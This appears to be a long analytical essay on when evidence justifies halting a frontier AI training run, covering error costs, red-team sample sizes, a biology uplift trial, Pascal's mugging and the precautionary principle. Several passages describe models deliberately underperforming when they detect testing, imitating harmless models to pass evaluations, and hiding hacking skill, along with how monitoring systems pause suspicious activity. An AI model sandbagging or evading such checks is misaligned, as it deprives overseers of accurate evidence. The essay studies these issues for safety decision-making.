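With a 5 per cent prior, the probability of danger is above the threshold before anyone runs a test, so the developer needs evidence that the model is harmless. It can continue only if its test results are at most 0.79 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a harmless one. A low threshold therefore reverses the burden of proof whenever the prior is higher, even without legislation.

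The decision reverses abruptly between a prior of 3 per cent and a prior of 5, although few developers could say which was theirs. Near the threshold, however, weak evidence can change the decision. At 3 per cent, a result only 1.35 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one would justify a halt.

The demand is much harder to meet for the twenty ambiguous runs, each with a 20 per cent chance of danger, because a reassuring result must be six times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. The test described above passes 90 per cent of harmless models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, so a pass is only 4.5 times as likely from a harmless model. A pass lowers the probability of danger from 20 to about 5.3 per cent, which is still too high, so the regulator should halt the run anyway.

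Both kinds of error can occur no matter who bears the burden of proof. *Statistical Error and Legal Error* (1988) makes this point about American libel law, where either the speaker may have to prove a statement true or the person who complains may have to prove it false. Likewise, a developer that has to show safety may use a poor test to justify continuing a dangerous run, and a regulator that has to show danger may halt a safe run because of a false alarm. Shifting the burden changes how often each error occurs, but the regulator needs better tests to reduce both.

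### A thousand runs

If ten of 1,000 training runs have the dangerous capability, the same test flags eight of them and 99 of the 990 harmless runs. A regulator who halts every flagged run stops 107, eight of them dangerous, and lets the other two dangerous runs continue.

At the costs in the running example, a rule that produces 99 needless halts and eight correct ones is the cheapest policy available. The 107 halts cost $214 billion and the two misses cost $100 billion, a total of $314 billion. Never halting would cost $500 billion, and halting all 1,000 runs would cost $2 trillion.

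The rule in this example produces about 50 needless halts for each miss, although a miss is only 24 times as bad as a needless halt. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, explains why the two ratios need not match. Many lawyers derived a 91 per cent standard of proof from Blackstone's ratio, but that standard can lead to any ratio of errors, even one in which courts convict more innocent people than they acquit guilty ones. The ratio of errors depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty.

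Halts behave in the same way. The table keeps the test and the 4 per cent threshold fixed and changes only how many of the 1,000 runs are dangerous:

| Dangerous runs | Probability of danger after a flag | Probability of danger after a pass | What the regulator halts | Needless halts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.02% | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.2% | Flagged runs | 99 | 2 |
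| 200 | 67% | 5.3% | Every run | 800 | 0 |

Changing the test also changes the ratio of needless halts to misses. If a stricter test flagged only half of the dangerous models but just 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the 1,000 runs, ten of them dangerous, would produce about ten needless halts and five misses. The total cost would fall to about $280 billion, even though the regulator would miss more than twice as many dangerous models. A regulator trying to keep to 24 needless halts for each miss would have no reason to prefer either test. DeKay concludes that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors, not setting a threshold.

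Another comparison is more useful to the people affected. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes weighing an innocent person's risk of being convicted against the risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. If ten runs in 1,000 are dangerous and the original test is used, the developer of a harmless model has a 10 per cent chance of a needless halt, and the public faces a 0.2 per cent chance that any given run contains a danger the test misses. If one such danger in a hundred led to catastrophe, the public's risk would be one in 50,000 per run. Whether that justifies a 10 per cent chance of stopping a harmless project depends on how large the catastrophe would be.

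A test with a fixed error rate is useful only within a certain range of harm. At a 1 per cent prior, a flag from the original test justifies a $2 billion halt only if the halt would avert more than about $27 billion. Above about $893 billion, the developer should halt even if the model passes, so the test no longer affects the decision. In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) proves a general version of this for specialised systems that must recognise tasks outside their competence. If the miss rate stays the same while the possible loss grows, the losses eventually exceed the system's gains. The operator must either reduce the miss rate in proportion or cap the damage from one miss.

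Reducing the miss rate is difficult because someone has to demonstrate the improvement. In Qian's model, the number of known catastrophic examples required to certify a detector grows in proportion to the loss, and a well-run system stops producing them. AI testers have the same problem, since they have no collection of models known to have caused a pandemic. They must rely on substitutes, such as a model the developer has deliberately trained to have a dangerous skill.

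### What a clean result is worth

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers to several hundred prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how reassuring such a result should be. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and the paper is a preprint, but its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it.

Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from the cost ratio L, in the manner of Kaplan's rule. A clean result is sufficient when its likelihood ratio is no more than:

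1 / (L × prior odds)

With L at 24 and a 5 per cent prior, this gives the 0.79 calculated above.

The next step is to find the likelihood ratio of a clean result. If an unsafe model answers each prompt harmfully with probability r, the chance of n clean answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. Kaur compares this model with an acceptable one that gives harmful answers half as often. If r is one in a thousand and the test uses AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, the unsafe model would still pass about 59 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.77, which lowers a 20 per cent prior that the model is unsafe only to about 16 per cent. If r were one in a hundred, a pass would lower the same prior to below 2 per cent.

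A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common harms but very weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur gives the number of clean answers needed when L is 100 and the prior odds are even. The other two columns apply the same formula to the 4 per cent threshold.

| How often the unsafe model gives a harmful answer | L = 100, prior 50% (Kaur) | 4% threshold, prior 20% | 4% threshold, prior 5% |
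|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 356 | 47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 3,581 | 467 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 35,833 | 4,672 |

None of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has more than 2,100 prompts. For harms that occur less than about once in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds of danger. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical risk is that rare, because nobody has measured the rates. But if a category of risk is that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging benchmarks for it and look for other kinds of evidence.

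The sample sizes depend heavily on the assumptions. They assume even prior odds, which are far from the 1 per cent prior used above. With L at 100 and a 1 per cent prior, the required likelihood ratio is 0.99, and 201 clean answers would replace the 92,097. If the acceptable model never gave a harmful answer, the developer would need only about half as many prompts. Other corrections raise the number needed. The formula treats each prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation between their answers, a test has only about 29 per cent of its apparent size, so 520 prompts count as about 150.

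Kaur's harm rates also measure how often a model misbehaves on a particular set of prompts. That is useful for deciding whether to release a model with safeguards, but a halt trigger usually depends on whether the model has the ability at all. One reproducible success is stronger evidence on that question than any number of failures. If a test wrongly reports success 5 per cent of the time when the model lacks the ability, a reported success has a likelihood ratio of at most 20. A ratio of 20 would raise the probability that the model has the ability from 1 per cent to about 17 per cent.

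A few attempts by skilled testers can provide much more evidence than a list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would find the capability 90 per cent of the time if it were present and would wrongly report it 10 per cent of the time if it were absent. Kaur calculates that a single failed attempt by this team provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean answers to prompts that draw out the harm once in a thousand. If the same team wrongly reported the capability 85 per cent of the time, five failed attempts would provide less evidence than that one. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore doesn't prove that a test is good. Kaur also warns against counting an expert's hundred linked attempts as a hundred independent trials, since each one builds on the last.

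### A trial that found no significant difference

Some safety tests measure how much a model helps people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

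Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

A developer with a low threshold should not treat "no significant difference" as a finding that the models were harmless. At the usual 5 per cent level, a significance test limits false alarms to one trial in twenty if AI makes no difference. It does not limit misses, which depend on the size of the trial and on how many people succeed. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, so few people finished the tasks that there was only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

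A trial like this would miss a real doubling about 64 per cent of the time, and would report no effect at least 95 per cent of the time if there were none, so its verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who had thought it 20 per cent likely that AI doubled the odds should still think it about 14 per cent likely after hearing only the verdict. The actual counts are somewhat more reassuring, with a ratio of roughly 0.4, because the group with AI did slightly worse.

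Limiting false alarms to 5 per cent suits scientists, who don't want journals to fill up with effects that aren't real. A developer for whom a miss is 24 times as bad as a needless halt should instead decide first how many misses it can accept, then work out how many false alarms that will cause.

The trial's other results suggest that AI helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with AI got at least that far. About 69 per cent of that group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than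 one planned in advance, though other versions of the model gave broadly similar answers.

An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, at which AI makes no difference, so it wouldn't satisfy a reviewer who wants proof of an effect. It also includes 2, which matters to a developer worried about missing a danger. But an effect as large as 3 is unlikely, and that is the trial's most useful finding for a halt decision, because nobody previously had comparable evidence against a very large effect.

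The trial gives little support for multiplying such effects across steps. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated a factor of 1.32, whereas multiplying the typical effect of 1.42 three times would give 2.9. In the earlier example of a weapon that takes six steps, a factor of 1.42 at every step would raise the chance of completing them all from 0.07 to 0.6 per cent, an eightfold increase.

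### What the trial leaves open

Hong and colleagues caution that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to it never uploaded a photograph of their work, even though a model might have used one to find out what was going wrong. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, one of the trial's authors adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. The trial also tested only whether novices could do standard laboratory work, not whether AI helps teams of experts to design something new.

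Some participants failed because they used the wrong materials or method, not because they lacked practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate from 21 to 41 per cent. In many cases the models had given bad advice, and the researchers also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial is therefore weaker evidence about current models than about the ones it tested.

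Even a large effect in the laboratory would not increase the risk of an attack by the same proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial showed a fivefold effect. Their range of estimates was also much narrower after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. A safety team could use such forecasts to convert a trial result into a value for q, the probability that the capability leads to catastrophe. The conversion would still be a judgement, because no outbreak has tested it.

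METR's author also points out that until recently, models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, which could help developers rule out danger. Models now do better than experts on most of these benchmarks, so a high score doesn't distinguish a model that would help an attacker from one that only answers exam questions. Trials with people can do this better, but Active Site's trial took many weeks, and four new frontier models came out during it. The author suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything. That may be acceptable if the developer can withdraw the model after release, but not otherwise.

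### Models that score below their ability

A model may do badly on a test because the testers failed to bring out its skill. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to choose the next step, as the original laboratory had done. It graded each of 20 decisions against 20 to 22 criteria, and the two best agents met about 41 per cent of them. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had knowledge they had failed to use. A safety team that reported only the 41 per cent would underestimate how much the agents could help a user who knew enough to supply the hint. Reilly and colleagues work for a company, Gamow Labs, and ran each agent only once per task, so the exact score is rough. Still, if a one-sentence hint can improve an agent's performance, any single score may understate what the agent can do.

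Testers can measure how often their procedure misses a capability by running it on what Kaur calls a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure finds the skill in the reference model only half the time, a failure to find it in a new model can at best halve the odds that the new model has it. A 20 per cent prior would fall to no lower than about 11 per cent. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the skill in them.

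A positive control is less helpful when a model performs worse because it has detected that it is being tested. Researchers have shown that language models can do this, and it was one possible explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's slightly lower biology score. The reference model may show its skill every time while the model being evaluated does not, in which case the measured detection rate will be too high.

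A small share of such models can reverse a decision. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 10 per cent and the test again flags 80 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. A pass lowers the probability to about 2.4 per cent, and the run continues. If half of all dangerous models underperform and look exactly like harmless ones, the test passes 90 per cent of that half. A pass then leaves the probability at about 6.4 per cent, and the developer should halt. The decision changes once about one dangerous model in five underperforms this way.

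Adjusting the pass mark can't separate harmless models from dangerous ones that imitate them. Qian proves that if all of a detector's information looks the same for safe and fatal cases, it must let through the same share of each. A test that passes 90 per cent of harmless models will also pass 90 per cent of the imitators, and a mark strict enough to stop every imitator would stop every harmless model too. To tell them apart, testers need information beyond the test answers, such as the model's internal workings, its performance after extra training on the task, or its behaviour when nothing suggests it is being tested.

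### How complete the testing was

Two safety teams may both report a 3 per cent chance of danger, though one has run every test it planned, with skilled testers and a positive control, while the other has run a single automated benchmark and guessed the rest. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this a difference in the weight of the evidence, as distinct from the probability the evidence supports. Both figures are below the 4 per cent threshold, so the threshold alone doesn't distinguish the teams. But the second team's figure could easily change with another week's work, which matters to anyone deciding whether to test further.

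The number of tests is a poor measure of the weight of the evidence. If every recent model passes a task, a pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and a hundred such tasks add almost nothing. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative, while a smaller set of difficult ones still separates the models. A trigger that required only a minimum number of tests would encourage developers to run the easy ones, so it would be better to name the tests that must be included.

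Outsiders often cannot judge how much weight a published result deserves. Kaur searched nine public documents from frontier developers for the figures needed to interpret a harm rate. Only one result came with the exact numbers of harmful answers and attempts, and none came with the information needed to correct for similar prompts. Kaur's reporting template includes all of these, along with the cost ratio, the prior odds and the detection rate on the positive control. A developer that completed it before testing could not choose a prior to suit the results.

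A missing test result can also be evidence of danger, because a developer that has seen worrying early results has a reason to skip the test that would confirm them. Suppose half of the developers with dangerous models skipped the test, compared with one in ten of the others. The missing result would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, enough to raise a 1 per cent prior to 4.8 per cent and justify a halt. A regulator can't know those proportions in advance, but it can remove most of the advantage of skipping tests by naming the required ones and treating any unexplained gap as a warning.

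## Deciding when the probabilities are unknown or very small

The formula p* = K/A breaks down when the claimed harm has no limit. A $2 billion halt has a threshold of 4 per cent if it would avert $50 billion of expected harm, 0.04 per cent if it would avert $5 trillion, and one in 2.5 million if it would avert $5 quadrillion. Anyone who puts a price on the loss of all future generations can easily reach a larger figure. At such thresholds, an anonymous email warning that a model will end the world would be enough to stop its training, while an equally baseless email promising that the model will cure ageing would make the halt look too expensive.

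### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger will do so, so the mugger offers 2,000 times as much instead. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is far less likely to bring back 20,000 livres than 100.

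The mugger then claims magical powers and offers Pascal extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, however many days he promises. Because that chance stays fixed, a large enough promise makes the trade worthwhile in expectation. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is about 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

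Pascal's first reply was better than his second, because he lowered the probability as the promise grew. A safety team should likewise lower its probability as the harm it considers grows. If it multiplies the chance that a model is "dangerous" by the worst outcome anyone can imagine, it repeats the mistake in Pascal's second reply. It needs the chance of that particular outcome, which will usually be much smaller. But nothing guarantees that the probability falls as fast as the harm grows. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) describes a mugger without magical powers who asks for a pint of beer, citing the tiny but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future.

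*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines fanaticism as the view that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than a certain modest benefit if the prize is large enough. The equivalent for harm is that, for any probability above zero, some catastrophe is bad enough to justify a halt.

Bradley Monton disagrees, arguing in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because someone who always follows the expected value will very probably end up poor and near death for nothing. The usual defence of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one in 10 quadrillion gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, so long shots can bring gains collectively.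 That reply is weaker for training runs, because if companies carry out only a few thousand frontier runs, a danger with a one in 10 quadrillion chance per run will almost certainly never occur.

Wilkinson credits the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead with an argument against ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. Wilkinson presents it in terms of lives saved, but it also works for lives lost. Nearly everyone accepts that one certain death is less bad than a 99.9999 per cent chance of ten billion deaths. That is in turn less bad than a very slightly smaller chance of a vastly greater loss, and so on. After about fourteen million steps the chance is below one in a million, and if each step was worse than the last, the final one is worse than the certain death. Anyone who ignores chances that small must therefore accept that, at some step, a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in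 harm, however large.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call views that refuse such trades timid and views that always accept them reckless, and find serious problems with both. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find it easier to reject one of the steps than to accept fanaticism. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should take a middle position, on which rational preferences can be incomplete and need not be fanatical or anti-fanatical.

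A regulator does not have to settle this dispute, but it should recognise that a cut-off can fail if it is applied to each run separately. Suppose the regulator ignores any danger with a probability below 0.1 per cent, and 1,000 runs each have an independent 0.09 per cent chance of being dangerous. It would let all of them continue, although there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one is dangerous. A cut-off therefore has to apply to the combined risk from all the runs a rule covers.

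Most halt decisions also involve probabilities far larger than the mugger's. If the capability leads to catastrophe 1 per cent of the time, a run at the 4 per cent threshold has a 1 in 2,500 chance of ending in catastrophe. Aircraft certifiers guard against much smaller chances. But people are bad at telling small probabilities from negligible ones. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

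### What the precautionary principle requires

Environmental law uses the precautionary principle to decide when a poorly understood danger justifies action. Governments adopted the principle at a North Sea conference in 1987 and in the Rio Declaration of 1992. According to Trouwborst's *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law* (2009), states must take effective and proportionate action when the best available information gives reasonable grounds for concern that something may do serious or irreversible harm to the environment, even if scientists are unsure of the cause, extent or probability of the harm.

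Trouwborst, a Dutch environmental lawyer, examines what counts as reasonable grounds for concern in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of a longer study. Such grounds require more than a hypothesis but less than proof that harm is probable, and they don't correspond to any particular percentage. They need not be scientific. He imagines that large numbers of dead fish appear in a river days after a new factory upstream starts discharging waste. Nobody has studied what the waste does to fish, and experts need several weeks to find out. He thinks the authorities may legitimately suspend the factory in the meantime.

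The European Commission seems to want somewhat more. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty* (2019) quotes the Commission's 2000 guidance, under which officials must already have identified a potentially dangerous effect and should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Both approaches would exclude the anonymous email but would probably accept a set of transcripts in which a model seems to hide its hacking skill, because the transcripts point to an identified danger.

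The principle also resembles K/A in how it treats the severity of harm. According to Trouwborst's chapter, states may act against significant harm and must act against serious or irreversible harm, and their measures should become stricter as the harm becomes more severe or more likely. Reasonable grounds for concern are enough to start the inquiry, but they don't determine how probable the danger must be before a regulator stops a $2 billion project. Trouwborst finds no general requirement that precautions be cost-effective in the strict economic sense, although the Rio text does use the word "cost-effective".

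Lawyers disagree about how binding the precautionary principle is. Trouwborst concludes that its core has become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, argues that it has not, because versions of the principle differ so much that governments share no expectation of what they must do. The principle protects the environment, and Trouwborst doubts that the customary rule extends even to food safety, so an AI treaty would need its own precautionary clause.

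### When both choices are dangerous

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing. Almost every choice, including the choice to regulate, carries some risk of serious harm, so a rule against taking such risks forbids everything. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but some patients die while they wait for the good ones. He thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Stone gives a similar example, in which releasing microbes to break down spilled oil is risky, but so is leaving the oil where it is.

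The same difficulty arises when a pause would hand the lead to a careless rival. A regulator may have reasonable grounds for concern about both the careful developer's model and what the rival would build, so the precautionary principle rules out both continuing and pausing. The regulator can decide only by comparing the two risks.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower precautionary principles. One concerns harm that nobody can undo. If regulators expect to learn more later, they should pay something to keep their choices open, much as an investor pays for an option to buy shares later. If keeping the choice open is worth $500 million in the running example, the net cost of the halt falls to $1.5 billion and the threshold falls from 4 to 3 per cent.

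This argument applies most strongly to publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall the copies. Continuing a run is usually reversible until somebody steals the weights or the model escapes. A halt can also be irreversible, since the developer may never regain a lost lead, and Sunstein recognised that regulation can cause irreversible losses too. Stone is more sceptical, pointing out that even eating a tomato is irreversible and that keeping a valuable option open can mean giving up more than it is worth.

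Sunstein's other principle, for catastrophes, is that regulators should at least take the expected harm seriously even when a disaster is unlikely. They may also add a margin, like an insurance premium, because a very large disaster can damage a society's ability to recover and so do more harm than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total.

The margin has to apply to the catastrophic harm from halting as well as from continuing. Suppose a regulator counts each dollar of catastrophic harm twice. A doubles to $100 billion, and the threshold in the running example halves to 2 per cent. Now suppose the halt would also add $10 billion of expected catastrophic harm by helping a careless rival. The threshold is then 24 per cent without the margin, 12 per cent if the regulator doubles only the harm from continuing, and 22 per cent if it doubles the catastrophic harm on both sides.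 Counting catastrophic harm twice therefore does little to justify a halt that could itself lead to catastrophe.

### A probability known only as a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory that people should maximise expected utility. Stone describes how the problem arises in practice, where experts may know the odds within each of two scenarios but have no idea how likely each scenario is.

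AI testing can easily produce this situation. Suppose a model has passed its tests. If the testers brought out its full ability, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it has the dangerous capability. If the testers missed something or the model held back, the chance is 10 per cent. The developer cannot say which is the case. A halt still costs $2 billion and would avert $50 billion, so the expected costs are:

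| | Danger 0.1% likely | Danger 10% likely | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Continue | $0.05 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |

One rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Halting costs at most $2 billion, while continuing has an expected cost of up to $5 billion, so under this rule the developer should halt. Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose cost could exceed that of the best choice by the least. If the probability of danger is 10 per cent, continuing has an expected cost of $5 billion instead of the $2 billion cost of halting, a regret of $3 billion. If the probability is 0.1 per cent, halting costs $2 billion instead of an expected $0.05 billion, a regret of $1.95 billion. Halting has the smaller maximum regret, so the developer should halt under this rule too.

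Fairly small changes reverse the second result:

| Change to the example | Least bad worst case | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Halt | Halt |
| Danger at most 6% likely | Halt | Continue |
| Danger at most 3% likely | Continue | Continue |
| Halt costs $3 billion | Halt | Continue |
| Halt averts $30 billion | Halt | Continue |
| Halt may cost anything from $2 billion to $12 billion | Continue | Continue |

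Worst-case reasoning uses only the top of the range, so the developer halts whenever that is above 4 per cent. This brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging, because anyone can raise the top of a range by imagining something worse. Stone explains that worst-case reasoning suits bridges because engineers know the dangers and can afford to build against each of them. American officials once had to use it when assessing a project's environmental effects, but the Council on Environmental Quality later dropped the requirement.

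In this example, minimax regret amounts to assuming that the probability is the midpoint of the range, although the rule looks more balanced. The largest regret from continuing is the top of the range times A, minus K. The largest regret from halting is K minus the bottom of the range times A. Halting therefore has the smaller regret whenever the midpoint is above K/A. Here the midpoint is 5.05 per cent, just above the threshold of 4 per cent. The decision reverses if the top of the range falls below 7.9 per cent, the halt costs more than about $2.5 billion, or it averts less than about $40 billion. Lowering the bottom of the range to zero does not change the decision.

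Someone who instead thinks the probability is as likely to lie between 0.1 and 1 per cent as between 1 and 10 would put the average at about 2 per cent and continue the run. Stone argues that when we know almost nothing, giving the scenarios equal odds is as arbitrary as assuming the worst. The developer can still use the range to decide what to find out. If better testing brought the top of the range below 4 per cent, or the bottom above it, the developer would know whether to halt without choosing a decision rule.

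### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that extreme outcomes could overwhelm any such calculation. Nobody knows how much the planet will warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure both of the most likely value and of how widely the possible values spread. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) shows that allowing for uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the warming increases. If people's losses also grow without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. He concluded that the right amount to spend on prevention depends heavily on how an economist treats the extremes, not that society should spend everything on it. He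 named runaway computer systems among other hazards that might raise the same problem.

A simpler example shows what this does to a halt threshold. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dangerous capability leads to at least $10 billion of harm, and that a $2 billion halt would prevent half the expected harm. The threshold then depends on how quickly larger harms become less likely and on the greatest harm possible:

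| A tenfold larger harm is | Harm at most $10 trillion | Harm at most $100 trillion | Harm at most $1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times less likely | No halt | No halt | No halt |
| 10 times less likely | 51% | 39% | 32% |
| About 3 times less likely | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

In the first row, the worst cases add almost nothing to the expected loss, and the halt always costs more than the harm it prevents. In the last row, each tenfold increase in harm adds about three times as much to the expected loss as the one before, so the threshold depends mostly on where the developer sets the maximum harm. Without a maximum, the thresholds in the last two rows would fall to zero. Nobody has data on catastrophes caused by AI that would show which row is right.

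The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the dismal theorem holds only under limited conditions. The distribution's tail must be fat enough, and society must be unable to learn about the danger and change course in time. People must also be so averse to losing everything that they would pay an unlimited amount to remove even a minute chance of it, and nobody treats the risk from asteroids that way. But he agreed that Weitzman was right to stress the choice of distribution.

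His point about unlimited losses carries over to AI if one counts only people alive now, because the possible harm then has a maximum, though a very large one. If one counts every future generation, there may be no obvious maximum. His point about learning carries over less well. Climate change gives decades of warning, but a stolen model could do its damage in days. Developers can learn during a run by testing at intervals, but only about dangers that appear in the tests.

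### Keeping speculation out of the calculation

A halt rule needs conditions that a claim must meet before anyone multiplies its probability by its harm. The first, which comes from the House of Lords' decision in *In re H*, is that a prediction of harm must rest on proved facts. This works for halts if the required facts are modest. A regulator might have to check that the transcripts are genuine and establish, on the balance of probabilities, that the model completed a named step of an attack. It can then halt the run even if the probability of the harm is 4 per cent or less. If it cannot establish such facts, no threshold applies, however terrible the alleged harm.

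This floor should not require proof of the danger itself. In Trouwborst's example, the dead fish were an established fact, although their cause was not. Even so, the regulator will miss a danger that leaves no trace in testing. Unexplained gaps in the required tests should also count as facts.

Whoever claims a danger should also explain how the capability would lead to the harm, which the mugger could not do because he relied on magic. For a model that can attack power grids, they might estimate a 20 per cent chance that someone steals it, a 25 per cent chance that the thief uses it against a grid and a 20 per cent chance that the attack causes a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give a 1 per cent chance that the capability leads to catastrophe, as in the running example. Critics can then dispute each step, and correcting a figure that is ten times too high would raise the threshold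 from 4 to 40 per cent.

Any list of causal paths will leave something out. A list that covered only theft and misuse, for example, would have omitted the Hugging Face attack. The estimate should therefore include an allowance for unlisted paths, based on how often such surprises have happened before rather than chosen to justify a halt.

The same conditions should apply to the dangers of halting. A developer that says a pause would let a careless rival take the lead should have to name the rival, prove how close behind it is, and explain why it is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The regulator should include the $10 billion in K if the evidence supports all this. If the developer can prove only that it has competitors, the regulator should leave the $10 billion out, as it would disregard an unsupported warning of catastrophe.

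## Matching the halt to the strength of the evidence

Halting the run is only one possible response to a claim of danger that meets these conditions. The developer could also monitor the model more closely, pause for two weeks to run better tests, or keep training but restrict who may use the model. Each response has its own cost K and averts its own amount of harm A, so each has its own threshold.

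### A threshold for each response

Doctors already think this way, often by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes how they may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. They want to be almost 100 per cent sure before they give toxic chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Closer monitoring is among the cheapest responses to a worrying AI model. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to adjusting it). If the inference in the rest of a run cost $250 million, monitoring it would cost $50 million. If this prevented a fifth of the $50 billion of expected harm in the running example, or $10 billion, the threshold for monitoring would be $50 million divided by $10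 billion, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a halt.

A cheap alternative also makes a halt harder to justify, so the developer should compare a halt with the next best response, not with doing nothing. Compared with monitoring, the halt costs $1.95 billion more and averts $40 billion more in losses if the danger is real, so the probability of danger needed to justify it rises from 4 to about 4.9 per cent.

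The smallest halts stop a single task. In OpenAI's system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This "cannot rule out" standard is reasonable because a needless pause costs little. If stopping a task costs $10,000 and would avert $10 million of damage from a real violation, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a real violation exceeds 0.1 per cent.

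Reporting a worrying result is even less disruptive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers how the US government should run its own AI project, recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that trigger a pause.

A finding that the developer broke a rule is an accusation, so it needs much more proof. If a wrongful finding is three times as bad as clearing a guilty developer, Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of 75 per cent.

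### When to test before deciding

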